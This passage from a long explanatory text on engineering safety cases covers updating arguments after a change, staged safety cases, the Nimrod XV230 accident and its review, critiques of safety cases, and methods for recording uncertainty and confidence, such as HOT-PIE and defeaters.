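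The operator runs 200 of these systems, with 400 sensors in total. The FMEA's 1% figure implies about four sensor failures after a year, but the maintenance records show 16. If the figure were right, 16 or more failures would occur by chance only about five times in a million. The safety engineer recognises a challenge (step 1) and puts a cross on the FMEA (step 2).

Step 3 starts with the claim that the components are as reliable as the fault tree assumes. The engineer checks whether the 16 sensor failures were dangerous. If 12 of the sensors had detected their own faults and shut the system down safely, only four failures would be dangerous, and the claim would hold. But all 16 were dangerous, so the claim is false and the failure rate is closer to 4%.

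With the new rate, the fault tree gives a different result:

0.04 × 0.04 + 0.00003 = 0.00163, or 1.63 × 10⁻³ a year

This is above the limit of 10⁻³, so the error undermines the argument all the way to the top of the diagram. The original estimate was almost eight times lower than the limit. That margin was too small because the fault tree multiplies the two sensor probabilities, so a fourfold error in each becomes a sixteenfold error in their product. At a sensor failure rate of 3%, the total would have been 9.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the engineer would have had to correct the estimate, but the goal above it would still have been true.

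The engineer also needs to know why the sensors failed, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If damp got into both sensors of a pair, the true risk could be much higher than 1.63 × 10⁻³, and the fault tree would need a new branch for the shared cause. Suppose an inspection finds ordinary wear and no sign of a common cause.

In step 4, the engineer considers the options. The regulator is unlikely to accept a looser limit. Restricting use to systems with new sensors would take most of the fleet out of service. More evidence will not help, because the existing evidence is clear. Kelly and McDermid point out that the path of the damage suggests the remedy, which here is a more reliable component. The operator decides to replace one sensor in each pair with a different model that has a well-documented failure rate of 1%:

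0.04 × 0.01 + 0.00003 = 0.00043, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year

The new model sends its readings in a different format, so the software has to change. The engineer therefore puts a cross on the software tests and goes back to step 2 for them. The supplier repeats the tests and they pass.

The engineer can now restore the argument from the top (step 5). The top goal and the limit of 10⁻³ stay the same. Below them, the estimate changes from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, the reliability claim now covers two kinds of sensor, and the FMEA gets a new version. The argument holds again, but the limit is now only a little over twice the estimate, and anyone planning another change should know that the margin is smaller.

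### Arguments that can absorb a change

Kelly and McDermid compare a safety margin to a car's crumple zone, because the margin can absorb damage to the argument before it reaches the higher goals. They also recommend supporting important goals with different kinds of evidence. In their example, the safety argument for a reactor control system claims that the system always responds in under 5 seconds. Analysis of the program code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time measured in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the tool that analysed the code.

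The measured times still support the main claim by a wide margin, so the engineers could accept the damage or postpone the repair until they have other changes to make. However, tests may not include the slowest possible case, and the argument is weaker without the analysis. Kelly and McDermid consider repeating the analysis with a corrected tool the most effective option. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update the worst-case figure in the diagram and leave the 5-second claim unchanged. They would also have to keep the assumption that the instruction times used in the analysis are correct.

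Different kinds of evidence help only if they do not share a weakness. If the analysis and the tests had both used an outdated version of the software, discovering this would undermine them.

### What the arrows leave out

An arrow in the diagram shows only where a change might have an effect. Kelly and McDermid stress that software cannot assess the actual effect on its own. Version 4 of SAM could follow the rules and prompt an engineer to consider each possible effect, but the engineer decided which paths to pursue. Kelly and McDermid found such a tool vital for anything beyond trivial examples. Later tools automated more of the search, but someone still has to judge the results.

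The diagram also leaves out some dependencies. In the control-system example, the failure rates in the fault trees might come from an FMEA, but no arrow connects the two analyses. If the FMEA changed, an engineer looking only at the diagram would not know that the fault trees had changed too. Kelly and McDermid advise tracing such effects between analyses before using the diagram, and recording the links in a separate data model. They had already worked on such a model with their colleague Wilson.

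The procedure also assumes that the diagram matches the written safety case. If someone edits the document without updating the diagram, the engineer will trace the effects of a change through an outdated argument. Adding references from each goal to the relevant part of the document reduces this risk, but someone has to maintain those too.

Kelly and McDermid's worked examples show that their procedure can be followed, but no trial has compared engineers who used it with engineers who did not, so it is unclear how many missed effects it would prevent.

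### Building the case in stages

The same diagram can guide a design before there is any evidence. Companies used to write the safety case near the end of a project, and Kelly describes what happened when British Nuclear Fuels did this at its Sellafield Alpha Reduction Plant. Designers completed a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards serious enough to rule out a convincing safety case. They redesigned the plant, again without considering the safety case, and the safety department found other serious problems. Only the third redesign, which treated the safety case as part of the design requirements, was acceptable.

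Even when a safety case written late succeeds, its argument may be worse than if work on it had started earlier. The people writing it have to defend the design they receive, so they may rely on probabilities where a different design could have removed the hazard. They may also no longer know the reasons for earlier decisions.

Defence Standard 00-55, a British standard for safety-critical software, required three versions of the safety case. Engineers issued a preliminary version after defining and reviewing the system requirements, an interim version after the initial design and early validation, and an operational version just before the system entered service.

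By the preliminary stage, engineers have a safety plan, a first hazard analysis, rough estimates of risk and targets for failure rates, but no detailed design to test. The safety case can still define its scope, list the main hazards and requirements, and describe the evidence the project will collect. It can also specify the programming languages and tools for each integrity level. The developer can show it to the regulator and find out whether the approach is likely to be acceptable before spending much money.

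Kelly's example is an outline argument for a new car braking system. Its three branches are the claims that the engineers have dealt with the hazards, that the system meets the relevant laws and standards, and that it is safer than existing brakes. None has evidence yet, but the outline already shows what is missing, such as a definition of "normal operation" and a choice of existing system for comparison.

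For the train, the preliminary safety case would contain the door hazard, the requirement that the doors stay locked, and a plan to test an interlock. The interim version could add the design of the interlock, a fault tree with estimated failure rates and the first bench tests, including the two occasions when the doors released. It would also list the question about sliding wheels, while adding a second speed sensor was still cheap. The operational version would need the tests on a real train, the maintenance company's agreement to check the sensor, and either an answer about sliding wheels or a restriction on use.

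As with controls in a hazard log, the records have to distinguish planned evidence from finished evidence. Otherwise, a box labelled "interlock test report" will look the same whether the tests passed or nobody has run them.

### Stages in current defence and nuclear guidance

Current British guidance divides a system's life more finely and continues after it enters service. The table shows roughly how the stages correspond:

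| Version in Standard 00-55 | Defence safety case reports | Nuclear safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Outline business case, full business case | Early design |
| Interim | Demonstration trials, design baseline, commitment to production | Before construction |
| Operational | User trials, introduction to service | Before commissioning, operation |
| None | Major changes in design or use, disposal | After operation, decommissioning, after decommissioning |

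In defence, the outline business case may compare several ways of meeting a military need, and ASEMS suggests starting a safety case for each. When the project drops an option, it closes that safety case and keeps it for reference. Because early versions rely heavily on assumptions, ASEMS also suggests a separate list of data and assumptions, which people with direct knowledge of the subject can review well before the safety case report is ready. The project has to consider disposal from the beginning, so that designers avoid materials or stored energy that nobody can later make safe.

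The power to stop a project also varies by stage. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011), an older version of the guidance, sets out who could "red card" each activity. Trials authorities could block trials, and release authorities could block entry into service. At the early business-case stages, when changes are cheapest, no outside body had this power, and the officials who examined the business case saw only a short summary of the safety report. The project's own safety staff therefore had to raise any serious objection.

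Nuclear projects face an additional constraint because a reactor's concrete structure is very hard to move once it is in place. In its current guide, *Safety cases* (2026), ONR expects the safety case before construction to show that the detailed design meets its safety objectives and that the layout will not prevent safe operation. Commissioning may then have two stages, first without radioactive material and then with it. According to Kelly, Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, needed safety cases before loading fuel, before generating power and before supplying the national grid.

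ONR expects a project to settle open issues before moving to the next stage, or to justify going ahead and provide a plan for resolving them. The safety case should include assumptions that affect later stages as soon as someone identifies them. Once a plant is operating, the operator also has to review the whole case, normally at least every ten years. The review covers the condition of the plant, changes in standards and experience elsewhere, so it may find challenges that nobody reported as individual changes.

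The 2026 guide replaced two earlier ones. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR says it wants safety cases to be practical documents that operators use to run their plants, rather than paperwork produced mainly for the regulator. The new guide keeps short definitions of claims, arguments and evidence but drops the 2022 appendix on CAE. It tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation and to judge whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. A nuclear operator can therefore use GSN, CAE or well-organised prose, but must still update the case when the plant changes.

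## The Nimrod safety case and its open hazards, 2004 to 2017

By 2004, British engineers had hazard logs, notations for safety arguments and a procedure for keeping a safety case up to date. Yet the Ministry of Defence accepted a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, in which 40% of the hazards were still open. One of these was a hot pipe that set fire to a Nimrod two years later.

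### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay, according to Judiciary UK's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech about the accident. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning. All 14 people on board died.

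The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, which he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The inquiry lasted about 20 months and interviewed hundreds of witnesses, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. It had no statutory powers and worked in the ministry's premises with some of its staff. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, nevertheless had no doubt about the inquiry's independence, because it criticised people by name.

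The executive summary, reprinted as Haddon-Cave's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, identifies the cross-feed duct, a pipe for very hot air, as the ignition source. The fuel most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling. Three design changes created the danger: the duct itself in about 1969, an additional air-conditioning system that used it in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

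Quite possibly, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority, the defence aviation regulator, explains in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* that the fuel probably came out of a valve that was working as designed, and that the duct was too. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) could easily miss such an accident, because no part has to fail. Finding the hazard required asking what was near the hot duct and how fuel might reach it.

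### How hazard H73 got through

From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE's reports left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk category. The two groups overlap, because hazard H73, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, the reports only vaguely recommended more work.

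A hazard should stay open until someone has checked its controls, but the people accepting the work have to know that it is open. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were open or unclassified.

QinetiQ was in a position to notice, but it sent someone to the critical meeting who had not been adequately briefed, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team had given the job to a fairly junior person with little supervision and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. The team also signed off the reports without reading them carefully. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, recalled that the sign-off took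 place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

In the third phase, the project team assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", Army Technology reported. He also admitted that the assessment contained mistakes.

At the 2004 meetings, counting the open entries would have revealed the problem in minutes. By the end of the third phase, a count would no longer have helped with H73, because the entry had a risk category and looked settled. A reviewer would have had to find and read the evidence for the "Tolerable" rating. This is the practical reason to link each logged decision to the analysis behind it, as well as recording its status.

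In November 2004 a duct in the additional air-conditioning system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. This was also a chance to reopen the question, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".

After the review came out, BAE Systems apologised unreservedly and accepted full responsibility for what it called failings in applying its internal processes (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). That description is milder than Haddon-Cave's finding that the company had deliberately kept information from its customer.

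### A safety case for a different aircraft

Even if someone had read the safety case, several of its statements would have misled them. The Military Aviation Authority lists errors that bear directly on the fire:

| Subject | According to the safety case | On the real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection near the duct | A system would detect and suppress a fire | That part of the aircraft had no such system |
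| Use of the duct | Only while starting the engines | Routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation | It kept the surface cooler than the air inside | It had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One per million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

At the stated rate of one leak per million flying hours, a leak every fortnight would require 26 million flying hours a year, or roughly 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. The error is smaller if the rate was for each coupling separately, because an aircraft has many couplings, but the authority still judges the rate far too optimistic. A maintenance engineer could have corrected it from the service records, and aircrew could have pointed out that the duct stayed in use.

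The safety case omitted the danger that fuel could come out of a valve just ahead of the duct, run back along the outside of the fuselage and get in again through joints in the skin. Crews had already seen fuel escape from this valve during refuelling, and FlightGlobal reported that the RAF had confirmed that flight testing had identified the risk. Nobody had connected these findings to H73.

### Why nobody looked harder

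Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case therefore only had to document what everyone already knew. The aircraft's record showed that a catastrophic fire was rare, but it could not show that the risk was acceptable or unchanged, since the refuelling equipment dated from 1989 and the RAF had been using the ageing aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s.

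Few people who flew or maintained the aircraft could challenge the assumption. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few there knew it existed. Even after it was complete, staff could read the whole case only at a single computer terminal on a BAE site at Chadderton.

Haddon-Cave also criticised the habit of paying outside consultants to write safety cases for aircraft they had sometimes never seen. Some consultants padded reports to justify their invoices, or gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors then checked whether the team had followed the process but did not assess the quality of the argument.

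The ministry's own team put H73 in the wrong category, so the 2017 speech overstates the point when it describes the Nimrod safety case as entirely outsourced. Doing the work in-house gives the people writing it easier access to pilots and maintenance records, but they still have to consult them.

The ministry also reorganised repeatedly between 1998 and 2006, and the organisation that supported its equipment had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave concluded that managers had put business targets ahead of airworthiness. If the replacement aircraft had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have been out of service by 2006.

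These weaknesses also appeared outside the armed forces. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard similar complaints when he later investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A railway inspector testified that safety cases by outside consultants had been completely ineffective, and another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

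### The proposed Risk Case and what regulators adopted

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but make them shorter and write them itself. Each aircraft type would have one "Risk Case" for its whole life, backed by one risk register. The new name was supposed to remind people that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. Front-line operators and maintainers would have a major role in writing the Risk Case, and the regulator would own it.

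The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in the statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). It set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 but kept the name "safety case", arguing that a new term would cause confusion.

It also changed the proposal on who should own the safety case. Under the rules that followed, the senior officer accountable for operating an aircraft owns its safety case in service, and the regulator audits it. This seems better than the original recommendation, because a regulator that owned the safety case would have to judge its own work.

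The MAA External Audit Panel examined the reforms in 2012, in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. The single risk register had become a common format, with the regulator making everyone use the same four-by-four grid for risks to life. Each operating authority held its own registers, and their consistency was still "work in progress". The panel found that operators and maintainers were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter.

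Haddon-Cave proposed a simpler definition, in which a Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are ALARP. The government accepted it for aviation, but the third issue of the Military Aviation Authority's manual uses the older definition.

The manual also describes problems that persisted after the reforms. The authority's audits found that safety cases too often stored evidence without connecting it to the safety claim. Project teams concerned mainly with equipment tended to run the safety cases. After a research report in 2016, the authority decided that a safety case should begin while the ministry is still choosing an aircraft, and that it should cover training, people and operating procedures. The authority refuses to supply a template because people could fill one in without thinking.

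Nuclear operators already owned their safety cases, so that industry had less to change. Haddon-Cave took the same recommendations to nuclear engineers in 2017. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2026 guidance, which favours practical documents that operators use, is consistent with several of them, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the Nimrod review was the reason.

### Kelly's traps

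Haddon-Cave thought that many people who sell safety cases should have to read *Are Safety Cases Working?*, an article that Kelly published in January 2008. Kelly described seven traps. The Military Aviation Authority summarises them along with Kelly's advice, which supplies most of the replies in this table:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | The design is final, so the argument makes excuses for its weaknesses | Start while the design can still change |
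| Document-centric view | The team's aim is to produce a report | Judge the argument and evidence, which the report only summarises |
| Approximation to the truth | A neat claim hides awkward details | Analyse this particular system in depth |
| Prescriptive safety case | Authors follow a standard clause by clause or copy an earlier case | Ask which arguments this system needs |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the safety case after acceptance | Write it for people who operate and maintain the system |
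| Imbalance of skills | People learn to write safety cases but not to criticise them | Train reviewers and give them time to object |
| Illusion of pictures | A large, colourful diagram inspires confidence | Assess the reasoning, whatever the format |

A safety case cannot be started early for an aircraft that has already been flying for decades. For old systems, McDermid and Kelly recommended starting from how people operate the system now, identifying the hazards and their controls, and deciding where the controls are inadequate. They advised against reconstructing the safety case that someone should have written originally.

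The "approximation to the truth" is most relevant to hazard logs. Kelly gives the example of a GSN diagram containing the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", supported only by a reference to the hazard log. The diagram would look the same whether none of the log's entries were open or 40% were, as in the Nimrod's log. Readers may also assume from the neat claim that someone else has done the thinking.

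On the illustrative train, such a claim would hide the question of whether sliding wheels look like a standstill (Q-01). The obvious fix is to replace the single reference with one claim for each serious hazard, linked to that hazard's controls, evidence and open questions. A reviewer who opened the claim about H-01 would then find Q-01 before signing anything.

A complex system may have hundreds of hazards, and a diagram with a branch for each would be unreadable. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings several yards long and warned against taking comfort from complexity. The diagram can stay small if it shows the principal hazards individually and groups the minor ones, provided the underlying records keep separate links for each hazard. Someone still has to decide which hazards are minor, and that judgement was wrong on the Nimrod.

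### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has objected to safety cases because of confirmation bias. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away signs that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint, calling many safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" that gave customers the answer they wanted.

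The Nimrod fits this description well. Its safety case listed controls that did not exist, and each error in the table above made the aircraft look safer. Random mistakes would probably have made it look less safe in some cases. But people believed the aircraft was safe before the safety case was written, and that belief might have spoiled a checklist or a test programme as well. One example can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of 30 years of apparently safe flying.

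McDermid and Kelly suggested changing a safety case's claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled", with a list of places where they are not. This makes it normal to report unfinished work. The change alone is weak protection against bias, because someone who wants to finish a project can be as biased about controls as about safety.

An explicit argument also gives critics something to attack. The Military Aviation Authority compares a safety case to a legal case that has to survive cross-examination, except that nobody may presume the system safe. The method therefore needs an opponent who has read the evidence. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but hadn't read the reports. Formal independence is not enough, so an approver could reasonably ask which objections the reviewer raised and how the team answered them.

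The objection is strongest when the same people write the argument and decide which hazards to look for. It is much weaker when a separate analysis is done first to identify unsafe behaviour and the safety case has to address everything found. STPA, Leveson's preferred method, can be combined with a safety case in this way. Engineers can also record reasons for doubt in the argument, a practice that developed mainly after the Nimrod review.

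### Evidence that safety cases work

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017, and the review concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is plausible, because an inspector could have found the duct, the leaks and the missing fire protection. However, the conclusion is a judgement about what would have happened, and a careful hazard analysis might have found the same danger without a safety case.

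There is little wider evidence on whether assurance cases work. A report commissioned by NASA (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. The examples show how people use assurance cases, but they can't show whether accidents became rarer as a result. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), by the same researchers, addressed the question more directly and reported many benefits that supporters claim, though direct evidence for those benefits remains thin.

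Official guidance rates assurance cases more highly than this evidence justifies. Slides from MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, cite a US government standard in a scale of assurance that puts mere assertion at the weak end, testing and analysis in the middle, and assurance cases at the strong end. In principle, a good assurance case is stronger than testing alone because it includes the test results and explains what they prove. But real assurance cases, written under pressure of time and money, are not necessarily better than real test programmes.

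Measuring the effect of safety cases on major accidents is hard because such accidents are rare. Suppose an industry averages one every ten years and then introduces safety cases. If they made no difference, there would be a 5% chance of going 30 years without an accident, so even a perfect record would take about that long to become convincing. Technology and management would change in the meantime, and new safety case laws tend to arrive with other reforms, such as the reorganised inspectorate that followed Piper Alpha. The Health and Safety Executive's early evaluation of the offshore regulations avoided the wait only by relying on calculated estimates of risk.

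Smaller effects are easier to observe. A team adding software to a CubeSat, a miniature satellite, reported that writing an assurance case drew their attention to interactions between the new software and the old, which led them to choose a hazard analysis method designed for such interactions. The engineers integrating the software found it useful to break the argument into smaller parts, but the team could not persuade them to adopt assurance cases to present review information. The team was judging its own work and had no comparison group. An experiment could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence with the same planted errors, show the argument to only one group, and count the errors each finds.

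Practitioners were still finding faults in each other's work 12 years after the Nimrod review. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) concentrates on topics where its members saw weaknesses or poor practice.

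## Recording uncertainties and doubts, 2011 to 2026

The Nimrod's hazard log at least had an entry for the hot duct. An engineer's suspicion that something might be a hazard may never be logged, because hazard records have fields for severity and probability that the engineer may be unable to fill in. Between 2011 and 2026, researchers proposed ways to record such suspicions during hazard analysis, and to record doubts in the safety argument.

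### How a suspicion disappears

In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) describe an imaginary safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment will work in a certain flight profile. Nobody knows, because the equipment's procedures contain no operating specifications. The project managers knew about the gap but did not expect it to need attention after the design phase, so they never followed it up. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too many tasks and could be distracted, but isn't sure that this matters for safety and says nothing.

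Both concerns involve epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could in principle be reduced. Random variation, such as the exact hour when a sound component fails, is called aleatory uncertainty. The missing specification is a known uncertainty, because people know what information they lack. An unknown uncertainty is a question that nobody has thought to ask. The pilot's workload was an unknown uncertainty for everyone at the meeting except the junior engineer.

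Projects need a record of known uncertainties, someone to return to them, and prompts that help people think of the uncertainties they haven't noticed. Leong and colleagues argue that projects handle both kinds badly. Under time pressure, teams concentrate on what they already know to be uncertain, and they drop some of those items because they seem unimportant at the time. Those items can become important later, since a system that seemed simple during design may behave less predictably when it starts working with other systems. Some questions also can't be answered until engineers validate the finished system.

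### The HOT-PIE method

Leong and colleagues wanted a prompt that covered every kind of cause. They reviewed the literature on more than 30 safety topics and found that each covered only part of the ground. A well-known classification of human error, for example, includes complacency and distraction but not faults in technology. They combined the causes into a checklist with six factors and 15 subdivisions:

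| Factor | Subdivisions | Examples from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Manpower, mental state, action | Expertise, fatigue, forgetting a step |
| Organisation | Management, policy, resources | Unclear roles, conflicting goals, unrealistic deadlines |
| Technology | Machine, physical properties, support | Incompatible hardware, corrosion, tool design |
| Process | Nature, phase | Delay, maintenance, training |
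| Information | Knowledge, error | Assumptions, conflicting requirements, unavailable data |
| Environment | Physical, non-physical | Weather, noise, contracts |

Each example is a possible "causal path", a way one thing can affect another. The method calls these things objects, and they can be people, components, activities or surroundings. An analyst picks two objects and a factor for each, then looks through the checklist for a path between them. When an engineer has to repair a runway, for example, the engineer falls under the human factor and the repair under process. One path between them is complacency. Another is expertise, since an engineer without the right training could do the repair badly.

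The analyst draws each object as a hexagon with one corner for each factor, and the diagram is named HOT-PIE after the factors' initials. A line from the engineer's "human" corner to the repair's "process" corner represents the path. The analyst can draw this line without being confident that the path is dangerous, and can make it more specific later, for example by changing "staffing affects technology" to "too few operators to run the machine properly".

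The method has three steps, which engineers add to whatever hazard analysis they already use:

1. **Recognise.** The team searches the design for causal paths. Definite ones go into the hazard analysis immediately. The team keeps the "plausible-but-uncertain" ones in a separate group instead of discarding them.
2. **Re-evaluate.** When new information arrives, such as a test result or the name of the engineer who will do the repair, the team looks again at the paths it affects.
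3. **Track.** The team follows the open paths through the system's life by connecting them to the safety case. This works only if the safety case starts during design.

The checklist can turn an unknown uncertainty into a known one, but only if earlier researchers had described something like it. A new technology may fail in ways that are not on the list, so Leong and colleagues warn against relying on the checklist too heavily.

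### The aircraft-braking example

ARP4761, a standard for assessing the safety of civil aircraft, includes a worked analysis of a fictitious aircraft. Leong and colleagues applied their checklist to one function in that analysis, "decelerate aircraft on the ground". The analysis lists five ways the function can fail, from losing all braking to braking unevenly, as well as conditions such as a wet or icy runway, a crosswind and an engine failure. It starts from a tree of aircraft functions, and such trees tend to leave out people, organisations and surroundings.

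The researchers took five objects (the aircrew, the ground crew, the aircraft's technical systems, the runway and the environment) and found three causal paths that were not obvious in the standard's example:

- **Distraction (CP1):** bad practices while the aircraft is slowing down could distract the pilot.
- **Hydroplaning (CP2):** on a wet runway the tyres may skim over the water, so that the automatic brakes' sensor does not detect that the aircraft has landed.
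- **Ground crew training (CP3):** air traffic controllers, logistics staff and the runway emergency team may not have adequate training for bad weather and emergencies.

Distraction and hydroplaning can directly affect the aircraft's design, so both go straight back into the hazard analysis as potential hazards. The standard's example already included wet runways. The new finding is the mechanism, in which a sensor gives a false reading because the wheels are not turning with the ground. The question about the train's sliding wheels (Q-01) is similar.

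The team analysing the aircraft cannot settle the training question, because it probably has no information about the ground crews and may want to concentrate on the design. In an ordinary analysis it might drop the matter. Under the HOT-PIE method, CP3 stays open. The paper describes the path in a short table and does not specify a full record, so the version below adds some invented entries:

| Field | Entry | Origin |
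|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CP3 | Paper |
| Statement | Ground crews may lack adequate training for bad weather and runway emergencies | Paper |
| Causal factors | Organisation (ground crew), process (runway) | Paper |
| Link to hazard analysis | The function "decelerate aircraft on the ground" | Paper |
| Link to safety case | The claim that emergency services can reach an aircraft that leaves the runway | Illustration |
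| Owner | The manager responsible for airport operations | Illustration |
| Information that would settle it | Whether the crews follow the international runway safety programme, and whether their emergency procedure matches the pilots' | Paper |
| Review trigger | The choice of airports, and the start of system validation | Illustration |
| Status | Open: plausible but uncertain | Paper |

If the ground crews turn out to follow the International Civil Aviation Organization's runway safety programme, the researchers would no longer regard CP3 as a safety concern. A cautious reviewer might also ask for training records, because an airport can belong to a programme without having trained all of its ground crew. If validation instead shows that the ground crew's emergency procedure differs from the pilots', CP3 becomes a potential hazard, and the team adds it to the hazard log with a link back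 to the original record.

Without the illustrative owner and review trigger fields, CP3 would be like the missing specification at the imaginary meeting, which people knew about but nobody had to revisit.

### How far the method has been checked

Leong and colleagues also judged how well ten standard diagrams, called views, represent the six factors. The views come from the Ministry of Defence Architectural Framework (MoDAF), which engineers use to describe military systems. Two views of resource constraints came closest to covering all six factors, representing four fully and people and the environment partially. The other eight did not represent the environment at all. Even a team that used all ten views would have gaps, because none fully represents people or the environment.

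The researchers also described how the checklist could fit into STPA. Analysts would use it while modelling the controllers and looking for unsafe commands. Definite findings would go back into the analysis, and the team would document the uncertain ones. The paper shows where these steps belong but does not include a worked example.

The people who designed the method did all of these exercises on paper. The braking example shows that the method can produce sensible questions, but the researchers already knew what they hoped to find. They don't report how many paths they considered and rejected, so it is unclear how much work it took to find those three. They also didn't compare engineers with and without the checklist.

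The researchers also raise scale as a concern. Five objects form 10 pairs, and each pair has 36 combinations of factors, so there are 360 combinations to examine. With 50 objects there would be 44,100. A team would have to choose which pairs to examine, and might skip the one that mattered. The researchers suggest entering the factors into a spreadsheet through a form, which would make the records easier to manage but would not reduce the number of combinations.

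They also proposed storing causal paths as safety artefacts alongside claims and evidence, so that engineers could track the paths through the safety case, but they did not build this. They suggested connecting the paths to confidence arguments, which some of their colleagues at York had developed several years earlier.

### Separate arguments for safety and confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), proposed splitting a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. When authors mix the two, they tend to include anything that might bear on safety, which makes the safety case long and hard to review.

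A gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence is called an assurance deficit. For example, testers may have used the wrong version of the software, or their test cases may not cover the safety requirements. To show where such gaps matter, engineers mark points on the arrows of a GSN diagram and write a short confidence argument for each. There are three kinds of arrow to consider, and the train example has all of them:

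- An arrow from a claim to smaller claims raises the question of whether the smaller claims are enough. A working interlock may not keep the doors shut if a latch breaks.
- An arrow to context raises the question of whether the context is right. Someone has to justify defining "moving" as 3 km/h or faster.
- An arrow to evidence raises two questions, whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate. The interlock test report (T-01) may be an accurate record of the tests and still contain nothing about sliding wheels.

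For each step, the engineers explain why it is believable, show that they have looked for gaps, and argue that the remaining gaps are acceptable. They can also use a known gap to decide where to look for evidence against the claim. For instance, if nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, there is a gap in the claim that it always returns a value, and the engineers should ask how likely an analysis would be to find a loop.

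Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to reduce an assurance deficit. Applied to Q-01, they would look like this:

- Change the design, by adding a speed sensor on an axle without brakes.
- Limit how people use the system, by keeping the trains off lines where wet leaves make the wheels slide.
- Strengthen the safety argument with independent evidence, such as records from other trains with the same sensor.
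- Strengthen the confidence argument, by extending the tests to cover sliding wheels.

Engineers can rarely remove every deficit completely, so they have to decide which to tolerate. The effort they spend on each should reflect its risk. To justify tolerating a deficit, they can argue that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument would still hold if it did.

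The paper's example is a hypothetical insulin pump. One doubt is that the word processor might have corrupted the design document. The response is that nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document. Another doubt is that a patient might alter the pump, so that the document no longer describes it. The response is that nobody has reported tampering, and that checks inside the pump would probably detect it. The second reason is better in both cases. Patients who tamper with a medical device may not report it, so an absence of reports is weak evidence.

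A large argument has too many arrows for each to have its own confidence argument, so Hawkins and colleagues advise starting with the steps that matter most for reducing risk. They say early experience produced clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument, but they give no measurements.

### Confidence from eliminating doubts

Another approach makes doubt the main subject of the argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), drew on an idea of the philosopher Francis Bacon, that people should believe a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. A reason for doubt is called a defeater, and there are three kinds:

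| Kind of defeater | Target | The authors' example | On the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety can't fly, because Tweety is a penguin | The doors released at speed on another operator's train |
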